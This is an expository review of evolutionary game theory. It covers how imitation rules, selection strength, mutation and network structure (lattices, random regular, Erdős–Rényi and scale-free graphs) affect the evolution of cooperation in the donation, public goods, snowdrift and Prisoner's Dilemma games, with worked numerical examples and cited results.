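The condition never holds in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and how far cooperation falls below one half depends on β and the mutation rate. For the donation game, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) gives a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's as −(c + b/(N − 1)), whatever the number of cooperators. The ratio of a lone cooperator's chance of taking over to a lone defector's is therefore exp(−β((N − 1)c + b)), or exp(−102β) with 100 players, b = 3 and c = 1. If mutations are rare, this population spends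 about 27% of its time in full cooperation at β = 0.01 and about 0.004% at β = 0.1.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculate the reward an outside institution would have to give every cooperator to change this. In the same example, a reward of 1.03 closes the payoff gap and brings cooperation to 50% at any β. At β = 0.1, a reward of about 1.25 brings it to 90%.

### A ceiling on cooperation

The condition from Antal and colleagues covers identical players who play in pairs. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Harry Foster, Vince Knight and Sebastian Krapohl ask what happens when players differ, for instance in how much they can contribute, and when the game involves the whole group at once. They prove a limit for a broad class of copying rules, which they call purely extrinsic. Under such a rule, players revise by looking at how others are doing now. A rule belongs to this class if it meets three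 conditions:

- The probability that a player switches depends only on payoffs in the population's current state, not on what anyone would earn after the switch.
- It rises when players who already use the new strategy earn more, and never rises when anyone else earns more.
- It has no built-in preference for either strategy.

Fermi imitation meets all three conditions, as does the Moran process. Under Fermi imitation, the revising player compares its current payoff with that of a model player, is more likely to copy when the model player earns more, and uses the same probability curve whichever strategy the model player holds.

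The theorem shows that the long-run average share of cooperators is at most one half under three conditions. Every defector must earn more than every cooperator in every mixed state of the population, mutation must favour neither strategy, and, when all payoffs are equal, having more cooperators now must not lead to fewer later. The last condition is mild, and both rules meet it.

The proof compares the real process with one in which everyone always earns the same. In each state, it replaces every player's payoff with that of the lowest-earning defector. This raises cooperators' payoffs without raising any defector's, so switches to cooperation become more likely and switches to defection less likely. When payoffs are equal, the two strategies differ only in name, so each has an average share of one half. Since the real process is less favourable to cooperators at every step, their average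 share in it can't exceed one half.

Random copying therefore leads to a cooperation level of one half, and following payoffs can only lower it. In the donation game above, cooperation is already far below one half at β = 0.01. The theorem adds little to the exact result for that game, but it is useful when players are unequal.

The more surprising consequence concerns a public goods game. Each of N players can contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Contributors get back r/N units for each unit they put in. If r is larger than N, they get back more than they put in, so players who care only about their own payoff should contribute.

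If N = 8, r = 12 and four players contribute 1 each, everyone receives 6, so contributors end up with 5 and the others with 6. If one of the others started to contribute, everyone would receive 7.5, and that player would have 6.5 after its contribution, 0.5 more than before. But the Fermi rule uses only the difference between players' current payoffs, and contributors currently earn 1 less. At β = 1, a non-contributor therefore copies a contributor with probability 0.27, while a contributor copies a non-contributor with probability 0.73. Because everyone gets the same share of the pot, r cancels out of the payoff gap, so raising r doesn't make Fermi players contribute more often.

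Foster, Knight and Krapohl contrast this with two intrinsic rules, under which players don't look at others' payoffs. In introspection dynamics, as in Blume's rule, a player compares its payoff with what it would earn by switching. In the example, a non-contributor would start contributing with probability 0.62. In aspiration dynamics, a player is more likely to switch when its payoff is below a target.

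The long-run share of cooperators was computed for populations of two to eight players across many values of r, β, the contributions and the mutation rate. Under the Fermi rule, the share did not exceed one half in any of the 28,000 settings. Under introspection and aspiration, it exceeded one half in 90% of the settings with r above N and in none with r below N. In simulations with 100 players and r above N, the share was still clearly above one half under introspection, but only slightly above it under aspiration.

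Intrinsic rules thus escape the ceiling only if cooperating is already in each player's own interest. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, introspection always favours defection, so it also keeps cooperation below one half. A post announcing *The Cooperation Ceiling* nevertheless uses that game as an example of the ceiling for extrinsic rules and says that intrinsic rules are not bound by it. Intrinsic rules instead fix a failure of imitation, in which players pass up a gain because those who have taken it earn less than those who have not.

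Introspection also requires players to work out a payoff they have never received, so they must know the game and what the others are doing. Aspiration requires less knowledge, but the target payoff has to lie between what defectors and cooperators earn. If it is too low, defectors are content and keep defecting, and if it is too high, everyone keeps switching regardless of strategy.

Whether copying or introspection is the better model depends partly on how alike the players are. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* uses introspection because a strategy that earns one player a high payoff may not do so for another, for example when they have different partners. This objection to copying is weak on a complete graph with identical players and stronger on sparse networks, where neighbours have different partners.

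The same differences in surroundings can also break the theorem's main premise, that every defector earns more than every cooperator. On a square lattice, a cooperator among cooperators can earn more than a neighboring defector, so the proof of the ceiling does not apply there.

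## When does a sparse network help cooperators survive?

On a sparse network, a cooperator can earn more than a neighbouring defector, but only if it has more cooperating neighbours than the defector does. Players copy their neighbours, so a copied strategy always appears next to the player it came from. Repeated copying therefore forms clusters of each strategy, and cooperators meet other cooperators more often than they would in a well-mixed population.

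### How copying builds clusters

Clusters form even at β = 0, when payoffs have no influence. Pair approximation estimates how strong this clustering is by tracking the share of cooperators, x, and how often neighbours use the same strategy. It ignores any pattern larger than a pair. It also assumes a very large population, the same degree k for every player, and no triangles, meaning that no two of a player's neighbours are linked (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026, *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*).

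Let r be the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours minus their share among a defector's neighbours. It is 0 without clustering and 1 if neighbours always match. Suppose player i copies its neighbour j. The two now match for certain, so their link has a correlation of 1. Player i's other k − 1 neighbours were two steps away from j, and pair approximation puts the correlation at that distance at r². Random copying leaves r steady if the correlations on i's links add up to the same total before and after:

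kr = 1 + (k − 1)r²

The two solutions are r = 1, where everyone holds the same strategy, and r = 1/(k − 1). On a network of degree 4 where half the players cooperate, the second solution gives a cooperator two thirds cooperating neighbours, compared with one third for a defector. Even when cooperators are very rare, about a third of their neighbours cooperate.

Clustering alone does not determine whether cooperators survive. They can survive in simulations with strong selection, but weak-selection theory predicts that Fermi imitation on a regular network never favours them in the donation game.

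### Simulations with strong selection

Szabó and Tőke simulated square lattices with between 40,000 and a million players. They set R = 1 and S = P = 0, so only the temptation T varies. This game is slightly milder than a true Prisoner's Dilemma, because a cooperator who meets a defector earns the same as a defector would. Players compared their total payoffs, which included one round against themselves.

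At K = 0.1 (β = 10), cooperators survived up to T = 1.847. At K = 0.5 (β = 2), they took over the whole lattice when T was below 1.269, coexisted with defectors between 1.269 and 1.664, and died out above that. On a large complete graph, they would die out at any T above 1.

Close to the upper threshold, the remaining cooperators lived in scattered colonies that moved, merged, split and sometimes vanished, much like outbreaks of a disease that barely sustains itself. The cooperators' share of the population fell smoothly to zero as T approached the threshold, following the same mathematical law as a standard model of such spreading processes.

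Close to the lower threshold, small groups of defectors moved around among cooperators. A lone defector earns 4T and each cooperator beside it earns 4 (three from neighbours and one from itself), so one of these cooperators soon becomes a defector. Each of the two defectors now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. If T is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 points earned by the cooperators next to them, so one of the pair soon switches back. The group therefore moves around instead of growing. Groups that meet can merge, and noise sometimes eliminates a group, so cooperators can take over the lattice.

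Most of this success depended on self-play, which gives every cooperator an extra point and every defector nothing. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, removed self-play and mapped the highest temptation that cooperators could survive at each noise level. On the square lattice, this threshold peaked at about K = 0.32 and fell to 1 as K approached zero or became very large. Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó (2009), in *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*, put the peak at only 1.078. A sparse network can therefore rescue cooperators under the Fermi rule, but on the square lattice only when defecting against a cooperator earns slightly more than cooperating. This is consistent with Wang and Perc's finding that cooperators needed very large benefits when players looked at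 a random neighbour.

### Why some noise helps on one lattice and not on another

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki compared three lattices on which every player has four neighbours, so any difference between them comes from how the links are arranged. The square lattice has no triangles. The Kagome lattice consists of triangles joined at their corners, so each player belongs to two of them. In the third lattice, players form fully linked groups of four, and each player has one link to another group.

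On the Kagome lattice, the highest temptation T at which cooperators survived was 3/2, at almost zero noise, and any added noise lowered it. To see where 3/2 comes from, suppose three cooperators, one of them called A, form a triangle and everyone else defects. Each cooperator earns 2. A defector in A's other triangle earns T, which is less than 2, and copies A. A now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The remaining defector in that second triangle is next to both A and the new cooperator, so it earns 2T. If T is below 3/2, 2T is less than 3, and this defector also copies A. The second triangle is now fully cooperative and can convert the next one in the same way.

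On the square lattice, the same process fails at the second step. In a two-by-two block of cooperators, each member earns 2. A defector next to the block earns T and copies the member beside it. A second defector, which touches both this new cooperator and another member of the block, then earns 2T. That member is not linked to the new cooperator, so it still earns only 2, which is less than 2T for any T above 1. At very low noise, it will copy the second defector if it compares payoffs with it, and the block starts to break up.

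Moderate noise helps because this disadvantage is small. With T = 1.05, the block member earns 0.1 less than the defector. It copies the defector with probability 0.99995 at K = 0.01, but only 0.58 at K = 0.32. A lone defector beside the block earns 1.05 while its cooperating neighbour earns 2, so it still copies that neighbour with probability 0.95 at K = 0.32. At moderate noise, players respond weakly to the small payoff gaps that hurt cooperators but strongly to the large ones that help them. With much more noise, players ignore both.

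The lattice of four-player groups contains many triangles but behaved almost exactly like the square lattice. Its triangles overlap only within a group, so cooperation cannot spread from group to group along a chain of them. The outcome therefore seems to depend on whether overlapping triangles connect the whole network. Preliminary runs by Szabó and colleagues supported this. The triangular lattice and the square lattice with eight neighbours behaved like the Kagome lattice, and the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles, behaved like the square lattice. A one-dimensional chain with links to first and second neighbours was an exception.

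Players could also arrive at a helpful noise level by themselves. In simulations by Szolnoki and colleagues, each player had its own noise level K, which others could copy along with the player's strategy. With T = 1.05 and five values of K on a square lattice, one value replaced all the others after about 1,000 updates per player. The remaining value was close to the one that gave the most cooperation when everyone used the same K. This selection works only while both strategies are present, because once cooperators have died out, all players earn the same and the values of K drift at random.

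Pair approximation predicts these results poorly. As noise approached zero on the square lattice, it predicted a threshold rising towards T = 2, while the simulated threshold fell to 1. Calculations that tracked blocks of four or nine players reproduced the peak at intermediate noise, but they were still inaccurate. Under strong selection, survival depends on the shapes of clusters, which pair approximation misses because it tracks only pairs of neighbours.

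### The replicator equation on a regular network

Pair approximation is much more accurate under weak selection. Local patterns settle quickly, while the overall share of cooperators changes slowly, at a rate proportional to β. The clusters are therefore almost the same as under random copying, and the formula r = 1/(k − 1) applies.

From this, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, derived an equation for large regular networks with degree above 2. Let aij be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, xi the share of players using strategy i, and π̄ the population's average payoff. Then

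dxi/dt = xi × (Σj xj (aij + mij) − π̄)

This is the ordinary replicator equation with an added correction, mij, for local competition. Under pairwise comparison, the correction is

mij = (aii + aij − aji − ajj) / (k − 2)

Under death-birth updating, where a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place, it is

mij = ((k + 1)aii + aij − aji − (k + 1)ajj) / ((k + 1)(k − 2))

Both corrections have two parts. The first, aii − ajj, compares each strategy's payoff against itself, which matters because copies of a strategy cluster. The second, aij − aji, shows which strategy gains more when the two meet, which matters because they compete where their clusters touch. Pairwise comparison weights the two parts equally, while death-birth updating gives the first part k + 1 times the weight of the second. As k grows, both corrections shrink towards zero and the equation approaches the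 one for a complete graph.

In the donation game, aCC = b − c, aCD = −c, aDC = b and aDD = 0. The correction for a cooperator against a defector is −2c/(k − 2) under pairwise comparison. Adding it to the original disadvantage of c gives cooperators a net advantage of

−ck/(k − 2)

This is negative for every benefit b, so defectors always win. Under death-birth updating, the same steps give

k(b − kc) / ((k + 1)(k − 2))

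which is positive exactly when b/c is above k. Ohtsuki and Nowak also studied a rule in which a player chooses among its own strategy and those of all its neighbours in proportion to fitness. They call this rule "imitation", though it differs from Fermi imitation, and it favours cooperators when b/c is above k + 2. The table gives the net advantage of cooperators on a network of degree 4 with c = 1. Only the signs are comparable between rows, because each equation leaves out a different constant that sets its speed.

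| Copying rule | b = 3 | b = 5 | b = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pairwise comparison | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Choice among own and all neighbours' strategies | −0.86 | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Death-birth | −0.4 | +0.4 | +1.2 |

Birth-death updating, where a player reproduces in proportion to its fitness and the offspring replaces a random neighbour, gives the same equation as pairwise comparison. Under both rules, a player competes directly with its neighbours.

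### Why death-birth updating gives a different answer

In a network of degree 4 where half the players cooperate, the clustering formula implies that two thirds of a cooperator's neighbours also cooperate. With b = 5 and c = 1, the average cooperator earns 9.3 in total and the average defector earns 6.7. Pairwise comparison still reduces the number of cooperators, even though they earn more on average.

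A strategy can change only where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours. On average, two of the cooperator's other three neighbours cooperate, so it earns 2 × 5 − 4 = 6. The defector has the cooperator as a neighbour, and on average one of its other three neighbours cooperates, so it earns 2 × 5 = 10. The average gap is therefore −4, whatever the value of b. Clustering gives the cooperator one extra cooperating neighbour, but the defector gets the same benefit from the cooperator itself. These benefits cancel, leaving only the cost of cooperating with all k neighbours, so the gap is −kc.

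Under death-birth updating, the rivals are two neighbours of the player who died. On a network without triangles they are not linked to each other, so the defector gains nothing from the cooperator it competes with. Both benefit equally from having had the dead player as a neighbour. The cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour on average, so its payoff minus the defector's is b − kc, which is 5 − 4 = 1 in the example. Cooperation is favoured when this difference is positive, which gives the rule b/c > k.

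In *Games on graphs*, Allen and Nowak (2014) proved the same contrast without pair approximation. Their proof covers finite networks that look the same from every player's position, such as a square lattice with joined edges. They assume weak selection and averaged payoffs, and call cooperation favoured when a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector. For cooperation to be favoured, a cooperator must on average earn more than its neighbours under pairwise comparison, and more than its neighbours' neighbours under death-birth updating.

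For the donation game under pairwise comparison, their condition is −c(N − 1) − b > 0, which never holds. The left-hand side does not depend on k and equals N − 1 times the averaged payoff gap between cooperators and defectors on a complete graph. For any two-action game, the condition is the same one Antal and colleagues found for the complete graph. Under weak selection and rare mutation, moving Fermi players from a complete graph to one of these networks therefore never changes which of two strategies selection favours.

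The network can still change how many players use each strategy. For the snowdrift game, Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation implies that the network enlarges whichever majority the complete graph would produce. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators make up 80% of a large well-mixed population but take over completely on a regular network of degree 4. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, their share is 29% in the well-mixed population and 7% on the network. The effect reverses at b/c = 1.5, where half of a well-mixed population cooperates. This agrees in direction with Hauert and Doebeli's finding that a lattice can hurt cooperation in the snowdrift game, although their simulations did not use weak selection.

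Allen and Nowak argue that pairwise comparison fails to support cooperation because a cooperator's neighbours receive more help than the cooperator does. Each of those neighbours is certain to have at least one cooperating neighbour. A common explanation is that players compete with the same neighbours they help, which wastes the help. Allen and Nowak consider this incomplete, because cooperation still fails when players copy along one network and play along another.

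For death-birth updating in a finite population, the exact threshold for b/c is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With 100 players it is 4.26 for degree 4 and 12.25 for degree 10, and from degree 50 upwards no benefit is large enough. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, found good agreement with this formula in simulations of 100 players on random regular networks. Experiments with people may not match it, because people may not follow death-birth updating.

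### Networks of any shape

Real networks are rarely regular. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives the death-birth threshold for any network under weak selection, including networks with links of different strengths. The method traces each player's strategy back to the neighbour it came from, then to that neighbour's source, and so on, so a strategy's history is a random walk over the network. When the walks that start from two players meet, their strategies have a common source.

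Let tn be the average time until two such walks meet, if they start at the two ends of a random walk of n steps. The longer this takes, the less likely the two players are to share a strategy. A cooperator always pays c, while a player two steps away pays it less often, and t2 measures this difference. The cooperator's neighbours are also more likely to cooperate than the neighbours of the player two steps away, and t3 − t1 measures that difference. Selection favours cooperation if b(t3 − t1) is greater than c × t2, so the threshold is

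(b/c)* = t2 / (t3 − t1)

*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives the times for a regular network as t1 = N − 1, t2 = N − 2 and t3 = N + N/k − 3. For 100 players of degree 4, these are 99, 98 and 122. The threshold is 98/23 ≈ 4.26, the same as in Allen and Nowak's formula.

Allen and colleagues computed the threshold for 1.3 million random networks with 100 to 150 players. Cooperation was possible on 71% of them, and the threshold was always above the mean degree. But networks with the same mean degree could have very different thresholds, and so could small networks with the same set of degrees. On a star, where one player is linked to everyone else and there are no other links, no benefit is large enough to make cooperation possible. If a link joins the centres of two large stars, the threshold drops to 2.5.

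Cooperation did best where players had strong ties in pairs. Suppose each player in a complete graph of 100 has one partner with whom it interacts, and from whom it learns, w times as often as with anyone else. Cooperation is impossible if w is 12 or less. At w = 100, where about half of a player's interactions are with its partner, the benefit of cooperation must exceed 4.1 times its cost. A dense network with a few strong ties can therefore bring cooperators together as a sparse one does.

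These thresholds are exact only in the limit of weak selection. In simulations with 100 players, they remained accurate when cooperating reduced a player's fitness by 2.5%. They apply to death-birth updating, not to the Fermi rule.

Wang, Li and Szolnoki give the corresponding condition for pairwise comparison on any network. For every link between a cooperator and a defector, they calculate how much more the cooperator earns, then add up these differences. Selection favours cooperation if the total is positive on average under random copying. In the donation game on a regular network, each link contributes a negative amount on average, as the border example showed. On a network with very unequal degrees, some cooperators play many more games than the defectors next to them, so with summed payoffs the total need not be negative. The claim that Fermi imitation never favours cooperation therefore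 holds for regular networks, but not for every network.

### How both sets of results can be right

The simulations and the theory agree in the limit of very large noise, which is the same as weak selection. In this limit, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki's threshold on the square lattice falls to T = 1. The theoretical condition for pairwise comparison in a large population is R + S > T + P, which gives the same threshold, T < 1, when R = 1 and S = P = 0.

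The theory also accounts for the effect of self-play. If a player plays one in five of its games against itself, Allen and Nowak's formula gives a threshold of T = 1.5 for Szabó and Tőke's payoffs. This lies between the two thresholds that Szabó and Tőke measured at K = 0.5, a lower one below which cooperators took over and an upper one above which they died out. A cooperator that plays against itself receives some of the benefit of its own cooperation, so cooperation can succeed even under weak selection.

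The results separate as β grows, partly because the shape of the Fermi curve makes imitation depend on the average payoff gap under weak selection and on how often cooperators are ahead under strong selection. Suppose cooperators and defectors meet on three links, and the cooperator earns 1 more than the defector on two of them and 5 less on the third. At β = 0.01, the curve is almost straight, so the average gap of −1 determines the outcome. A revising defector copies the cooperator with an average probability of 0.4975, and defection slowly gains. At β = 10, a lead of 1 makes copying almost certain, and a deficit of 1 already makes it so unlikely that a deficit of 5 has almost the same effect. The average probability rises to 0.67, and cooperation gains.

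Strong selection also reshapes the clusters, whose form under weak selection comes from random copying. Exposed cooperators disappear and well-protected ones remain, so the links between cooperators and defectors are no longer a random sample.

The two approaches also measure success differently. In theoretical work, researchers usually start with one cooperator and calculate whether its chance of taking over is above 1/N. In simulations, they start with many cooperators and check whether any are left after a long time. In a large population with strong selection, both strategies can coexist for so long that the chance of eventual takeover is a poor guide to what an observer would see. Wang, Li and Szolnoki illustrate this with death-birth updating on a lattice of 10,000 players with T = 1.7. At β = 0.01, the population drifted quickly to a single strategy, but at β = 0.1 it settled into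 a lasting mixture.

The review *Evolutionary game theory* likewise concludes that the two limits are not comparable. The outcome does not always change steadily between them, either. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* (McAvoy, Rao and Hauert, 2021) describes an intermediate "sweet spot", with enough noise for rare mutants to establish themselves and enough selection for them to spread, where helpful behaviour can evolve in models that researchers had thought unfavourable to it. The peak at K = 0.32 on the square lattice is a similar effect, although it concerns survival rather than the spread of new mutants.

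Theory is unlikely to replace simulation between the two limits. Allen and colleagues note that, for arbitrary selection intensity, no efficient general method can exist unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Even under weak selection, the exact calculations that Wang, Li and Szolnoki report cover at most about 5,000 players, while a laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000.

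### When players also change for other reasons

The weak-selection results above assume that mutation is rare or absent, but people may often change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to what their neighbours earn. The mutation rate can affect which of two strategies is more common on a sparse network, although Antal and colleagues showed that it never does on a complete graph.

Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, used the Fermi rule with summed payoffs. In their model, a player who updates switches strategy with probability μ regardless of payoffs, and otherwise considers copying a random neighbour. These neutral changes favour neither strategy. When μ is close to 1 and β is small, cooperators are more common than defectors if

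((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))R + S > T + ((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))P

Here κ is the average of the network's mean degree and the mean degree of players' neighbours. On a regular network, κ equals k.

The formula follows from the loss of clustering. Frequent neutral changes break up clusters, so a player's neighbours cooperate with probability one half whatever the player does. When a cooperator and a defector are linked, the defector is certain to have one cooperating neighbour and the cooperator one defecting neighbour. Their other k − 1 neighbours are the same on average. Clustering no longer gives the cooperator an extra cooperating neighbour to offset the defector's advantage, so in the donation game the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's falls from −kc to −(kc + b).

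On a complete graph, κ is N − 1 and the formula becomes Antal and colleagues' condition. On a regular network of degree 4, the fraction (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) is 0.6, compared with almost 1 for a large population with rare mutation. Mutual cooperation then counts for less, and the direction of selection can change. In a stag hunt with R = 5, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, selection favours cooperators when neutral changes are rare, because R + S = 5 is greater than T + P = 4. When neutral changes are frequent, selection favours defectors, because 0.6 × 5 + 0 = 3 is less than 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.6.

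In simulations, Mittal and colleagues found a similar reversal in the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks with very unequal degrees. When neutral changes were rare, selection could favour cooperators. When nine in ten updates were neutral, both weak and strong selection favoured cooperators only in games where cooperating is already each player's best reply. Unequal degrees still made the condition for favouring cooperators somewhat easier to meet, though less so under strong selection.

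The limit of frequent neutral changes is an extreme case that mainly shows which strategy selection favours. If players copy in only one update in ten, the long-run share of cooperators stays close to one half whichever strategy that is. When neutral changes were rare, small differences in their rate noticeably shifted the conditions for cooperation, while at high rates the conditions hardly moved. Modellers therefore need to report the rate of neutral change for a sparse network, along with β and the copying rule.

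## How does a random graph differ from a complete one, and what does mean degree do?

Most of the exact results so far apply to networks where every player has the same number of neighbours. In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, some players have more neighbours than others, and players have fewer neighbours than in a complete graph. A player's neighbours are rarely linked to each other, most pairs of players are more than one step apart, and a few players may have no links at all.

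### The same 100 players on two graphs

On a random graph of 100 players with mean degree 6, each pair is linked with probability 6/99, or about 0.061. This gives about 300 links, compared with 4,950 on the complete graph.

Roughly seven in eight players on this graph have between three and nine neighbours. This spread matters when payoffs are summed. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, if half of everyone's neighbours cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.5 per game on average and a defector earns 1.5. A cooperator with nine neighbours therefore has the same expected total as a defector with three. A player with 12 neighbours is also chosen as the model player about twice as often as one with 6, because more players can choose it when they look for someone to copy.

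In a random graph, two neighbours of the same player are no more likely to be linked than any other pair, so they are linked about 6% of the time. A player with six neighbours has 15 pairs of neighbours, and on average just under one of those pairs is linked. If the population grows to 10,000 players while the mean degree stays at 6, the chance that two neighbours are linked falls to 0.06%. Large sparse random graphs therefore contain almost no triangles.

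The usual estimate of the distance between two players on a random graph is ln N / ln z, about 2.6 links here. A new strategy therefore needs only a few copying events to reach distant players, though at least one more than on a complete graph.

The table shows how these properties change with mean degree for 100 players. The last column gives the average number of other players within two steps.

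| Mean degree | Link probability | Players expected to have no neighbour | Linked pairs among a player's neighbours | Players within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.040 | 1.7 | 4% | 18 |
| 6 | 0.061 | 0.2 | 6% | 34 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.003 | 10% | 66 |
| 20 | 0.202 | practically 0 | 20% | 98 |
| 99 (complete) | 1 | 0 | 100% | 99 |

At mean degree 4, about four in five such random graphs contain an isolated player, which keeps its first strategy forever unless it mutates. If half the players start as cooperators, a simulation may end with 1% cooperation because of a single isolated cooperator. An isolated player's average payoff is also undefined, since it plays no games.

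A common remedy is to keep only the largest connected part of the graph, as María Pereda and Gabrielle Muller did in *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks*. With 1,000 players and a mean degree of 4, this removes about 20 of them.

### How many neighbours are enough?

Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation for large regular networks under weak selection shows how quickly the outcome approaches that of a complete graph as players gain neighbours. For the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 1, it gives these long-run shares of cooperators:

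| Degree | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 4 | 100% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 10 | 87.5% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 50 | 81% |
| Large complete graph | 80% |

This calculation depends on the number of neighbours, not the share of the population they make up. A player with 50 neighbours among a million others is in nearly the same position as one linked to everybody. The calculation assumes equal degrees and no triangles, so it is only a rough guide to random graphs.

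In *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks*, Erovenko and Broom (2023) used simulations to look for the point of agreement. Their 50 players each had a home on the network and moved around it for ten steps, and each move lowered their payoff. At every step, players who met in the same place played a public goods game. After the tenth step they went home, and one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, reproduced and replaced another.

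At each of ten movement costs, Erovenko and Broom checked whether selection favoured cooperators, defectors, both as newcomers, or neither. They then raised the mean degree until the results matched the complete graph's at every cost. Random regular graphs matched once the degree reached 6. Erdős–Rényi graphs matched once the link probability reached 0.2, a mean degree of about 9.8; extra runs at probabilities from 0.11 to 0.19 did not match. Scale-free graphs, in which a few players have very many links, matched from a mean degree of about 10.6.

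Unequal degrees seem to delay the match, since a random regular graph of degree 6 passed the test while random graphs with a higher mean degree failed. These results do not carry over directly to Fermi imitation, because the players moved and strategies spread by reproduction. The complete graph was also the best of the basic networks for cooperation in this model, because cooperators could leave a group of defectors and gather elsewhere. The test compared only the direction of selection, so the probabilities of takeover could still differ slightly after the match.

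Zino, Como and Fagnani (2018) studied imitation on a much larger random graph in *On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks*. They proved results for a broad class of copying rules on the complete graph, then simulated 5,000 players choosing between two actions on a random graph with link probability 0.02, so each player had about 100 neighbours. A player who looked at someone earning 1 more copied them with probability 0.75, close to the 0.73 that the Fermi function gives at β = 1.

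In this game, the expected share of players using the first action stops changing at 1/4 and at 3/4. In simulations on a complete graph, the share stayed near 1/4 until chance pushed it higher, then rose to 3/4 and stayed there. It followed a very similar path on the random graph, although that graph had only 2% of the possible links.

This is weak evidence that 100 neighbours are enough in general, because payoffs in the model depended on the actions of the whole population, and only copying followed the links. Players using the same action earned the same amount wherever they were, so clusters could not protect anyone. On a regular network, such a process must have the same odds of moving up rather than down as on a complete graph, because either player in a mixed pair is equally likely to be drawn first, so the links can change only the pace. Zino and colleagues found the same behaviour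 on a square lattice, where each player has only four neighbours.

When payoffs also come from neighbours, mean degree has a visible effect. In their multiplex study, Pereda and Muller compared random and scale-free graphs at mean degrees 4 and 16, with K = 0.1 and summed payoffs. They used Szabó and Tőke's mild Prisoner's Dilemma but made some cooperators vigilant. A defector earns less from exploiting a cooperator who has vigilant neighbours. If all the cooperator's neighbours are vigilant, the temptation falls to 1, so the defector gains nothing by exploiting it.

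In one version of the model, a cooperator became vigilant if at least 30% of its direct neighbours had been vigilant in the previous round. On the random graph with mean degree 4, cooperation collapsed at a temptation of about 1.3. With mean degree 16, it collapsed at about 1.1, much closer to the limit of 1 for a large complete graph without vigilance. The vigilance feedback probably raised both values, so they are not thresholds for the game without vigilance.

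Raising the degree from 4 to 16 also made selection about four times stronger, because the payoffs were summed. This probably explains little of the difference, since at degree 4 copying already nearly always favored the higher payoff. In Pereda and Muller's robustness checks, halving or doubling K changed their results by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average.

Cooperation can rise as players gain neighbours. *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on heterogeneous Newman-Watts small-world network* studied players on a ring with added random shortcuts. At a temptation of 1.1, more shortcuts increased cooperation, though a nearly complete network would suppress it.

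### Random links without unequal degrees

Unlike a lattice, an Erdős–Rényi graph has random links and varying degrees. A random regular graph separates these effects, since its links are random but every player has the same degree. Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in noisy case*, used such graphs with degree 4, the Fermi rule and the same mild Prisoner's Dilemma, without vigilance. Their populations ranged from 40,000 to 4 million players.

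One of the graphs studied had essentially no triangles, and its loops were so long that any small part of it looked like a branching tree. It behaved much like the square lattice, and the highest temptation cooperators could survive again peaked at moderate noise (K ≈ 0.37). At most noise levels, though, this limit was higher than on the lattice.

Vukov and colleagues attribute the advantage to the lack of loops. At moderate noise, cooperation grows outward in branches, as players occasionally copy a cooperator who earns less. On a lattice, these branches often meet, and a defector at the meeting point stops the growth by exploiting cooperating neighbours on both sides. On a tree, branches never meet. The real graph is finite and many branches start at once, so some blocking still occurs.

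In the other graph, each player belonged to two triangles, and the triangles were joined at random. It is the random counterpart of the Kagome lattice, where cooperation can spread from one triangle to the next. As on that lattice, noise only lowered the threshold. Below K ≈ 0.4, this graph sustained cooperation at higher temptations than the triangle-free graph, the square lattice or the Kagome lattice. Above that level, the triangle-free graph did best.

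A ranking of networks at one value of β may therefore reverse at another. The result also supports the conjecture by Szabó and colleagues that connected triangles help cooperation at low noise, whether or not the network has a spatial layout.

The graphs compared here all have equal degrees, so hubs cannot explain the differences between them. Randomly placed links alone help cooperators under the Fermi rule, at least in a game where an exploited cooperator earns no less than a player in mutual defection. A sparse Erdős–Rényi graph also has few triangles, but its degrees are unequal and, at low mean degree, some players have no neighbors.

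*Extended Pair Approximation of Evolutionary Game on Complex Networks* (Morita, 2008) extended the usual pair approximation to estimate the separate effects of unequal degrees and triangles. A wider spread of degrees had the same effect as players moving around more, and more triangles had the same effect as fewer neighbours. Movement mixes partners, so by this estimate unequal degrees should make a network more like a complete graph. But pair approximation is unreliable at strong selection. Vukov and colleagues had to track clusters of 11 players to reproduce the loss of cooperation at very low noise on the triangle-free graph, because clusters of five or eight gave the wrong answer.

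### Hubs

Degrees on an Erdős–Rényi graph vary only moderately. With 1,000 players and a mean degree of 4, the best-connected player usually has about 11 or 12 neighbours. Barabási–Albert networks, the most common scale-free model, grow by adding players who tend to link to those with many links already. In a network of the same size and mean degree, the largest hub has roughly 60 neighbours.

In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco found that cooperation does very well on networks with very unequal degrees. Half of the players cooperated at the start, and players summed their payoffs and copied others with a probability proportional to the payoff gap. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) studied several social dilemmas on networks ranging from nearly equal to very unequal degrees. In every dilemma, more unequal degrees led to more cooperation.

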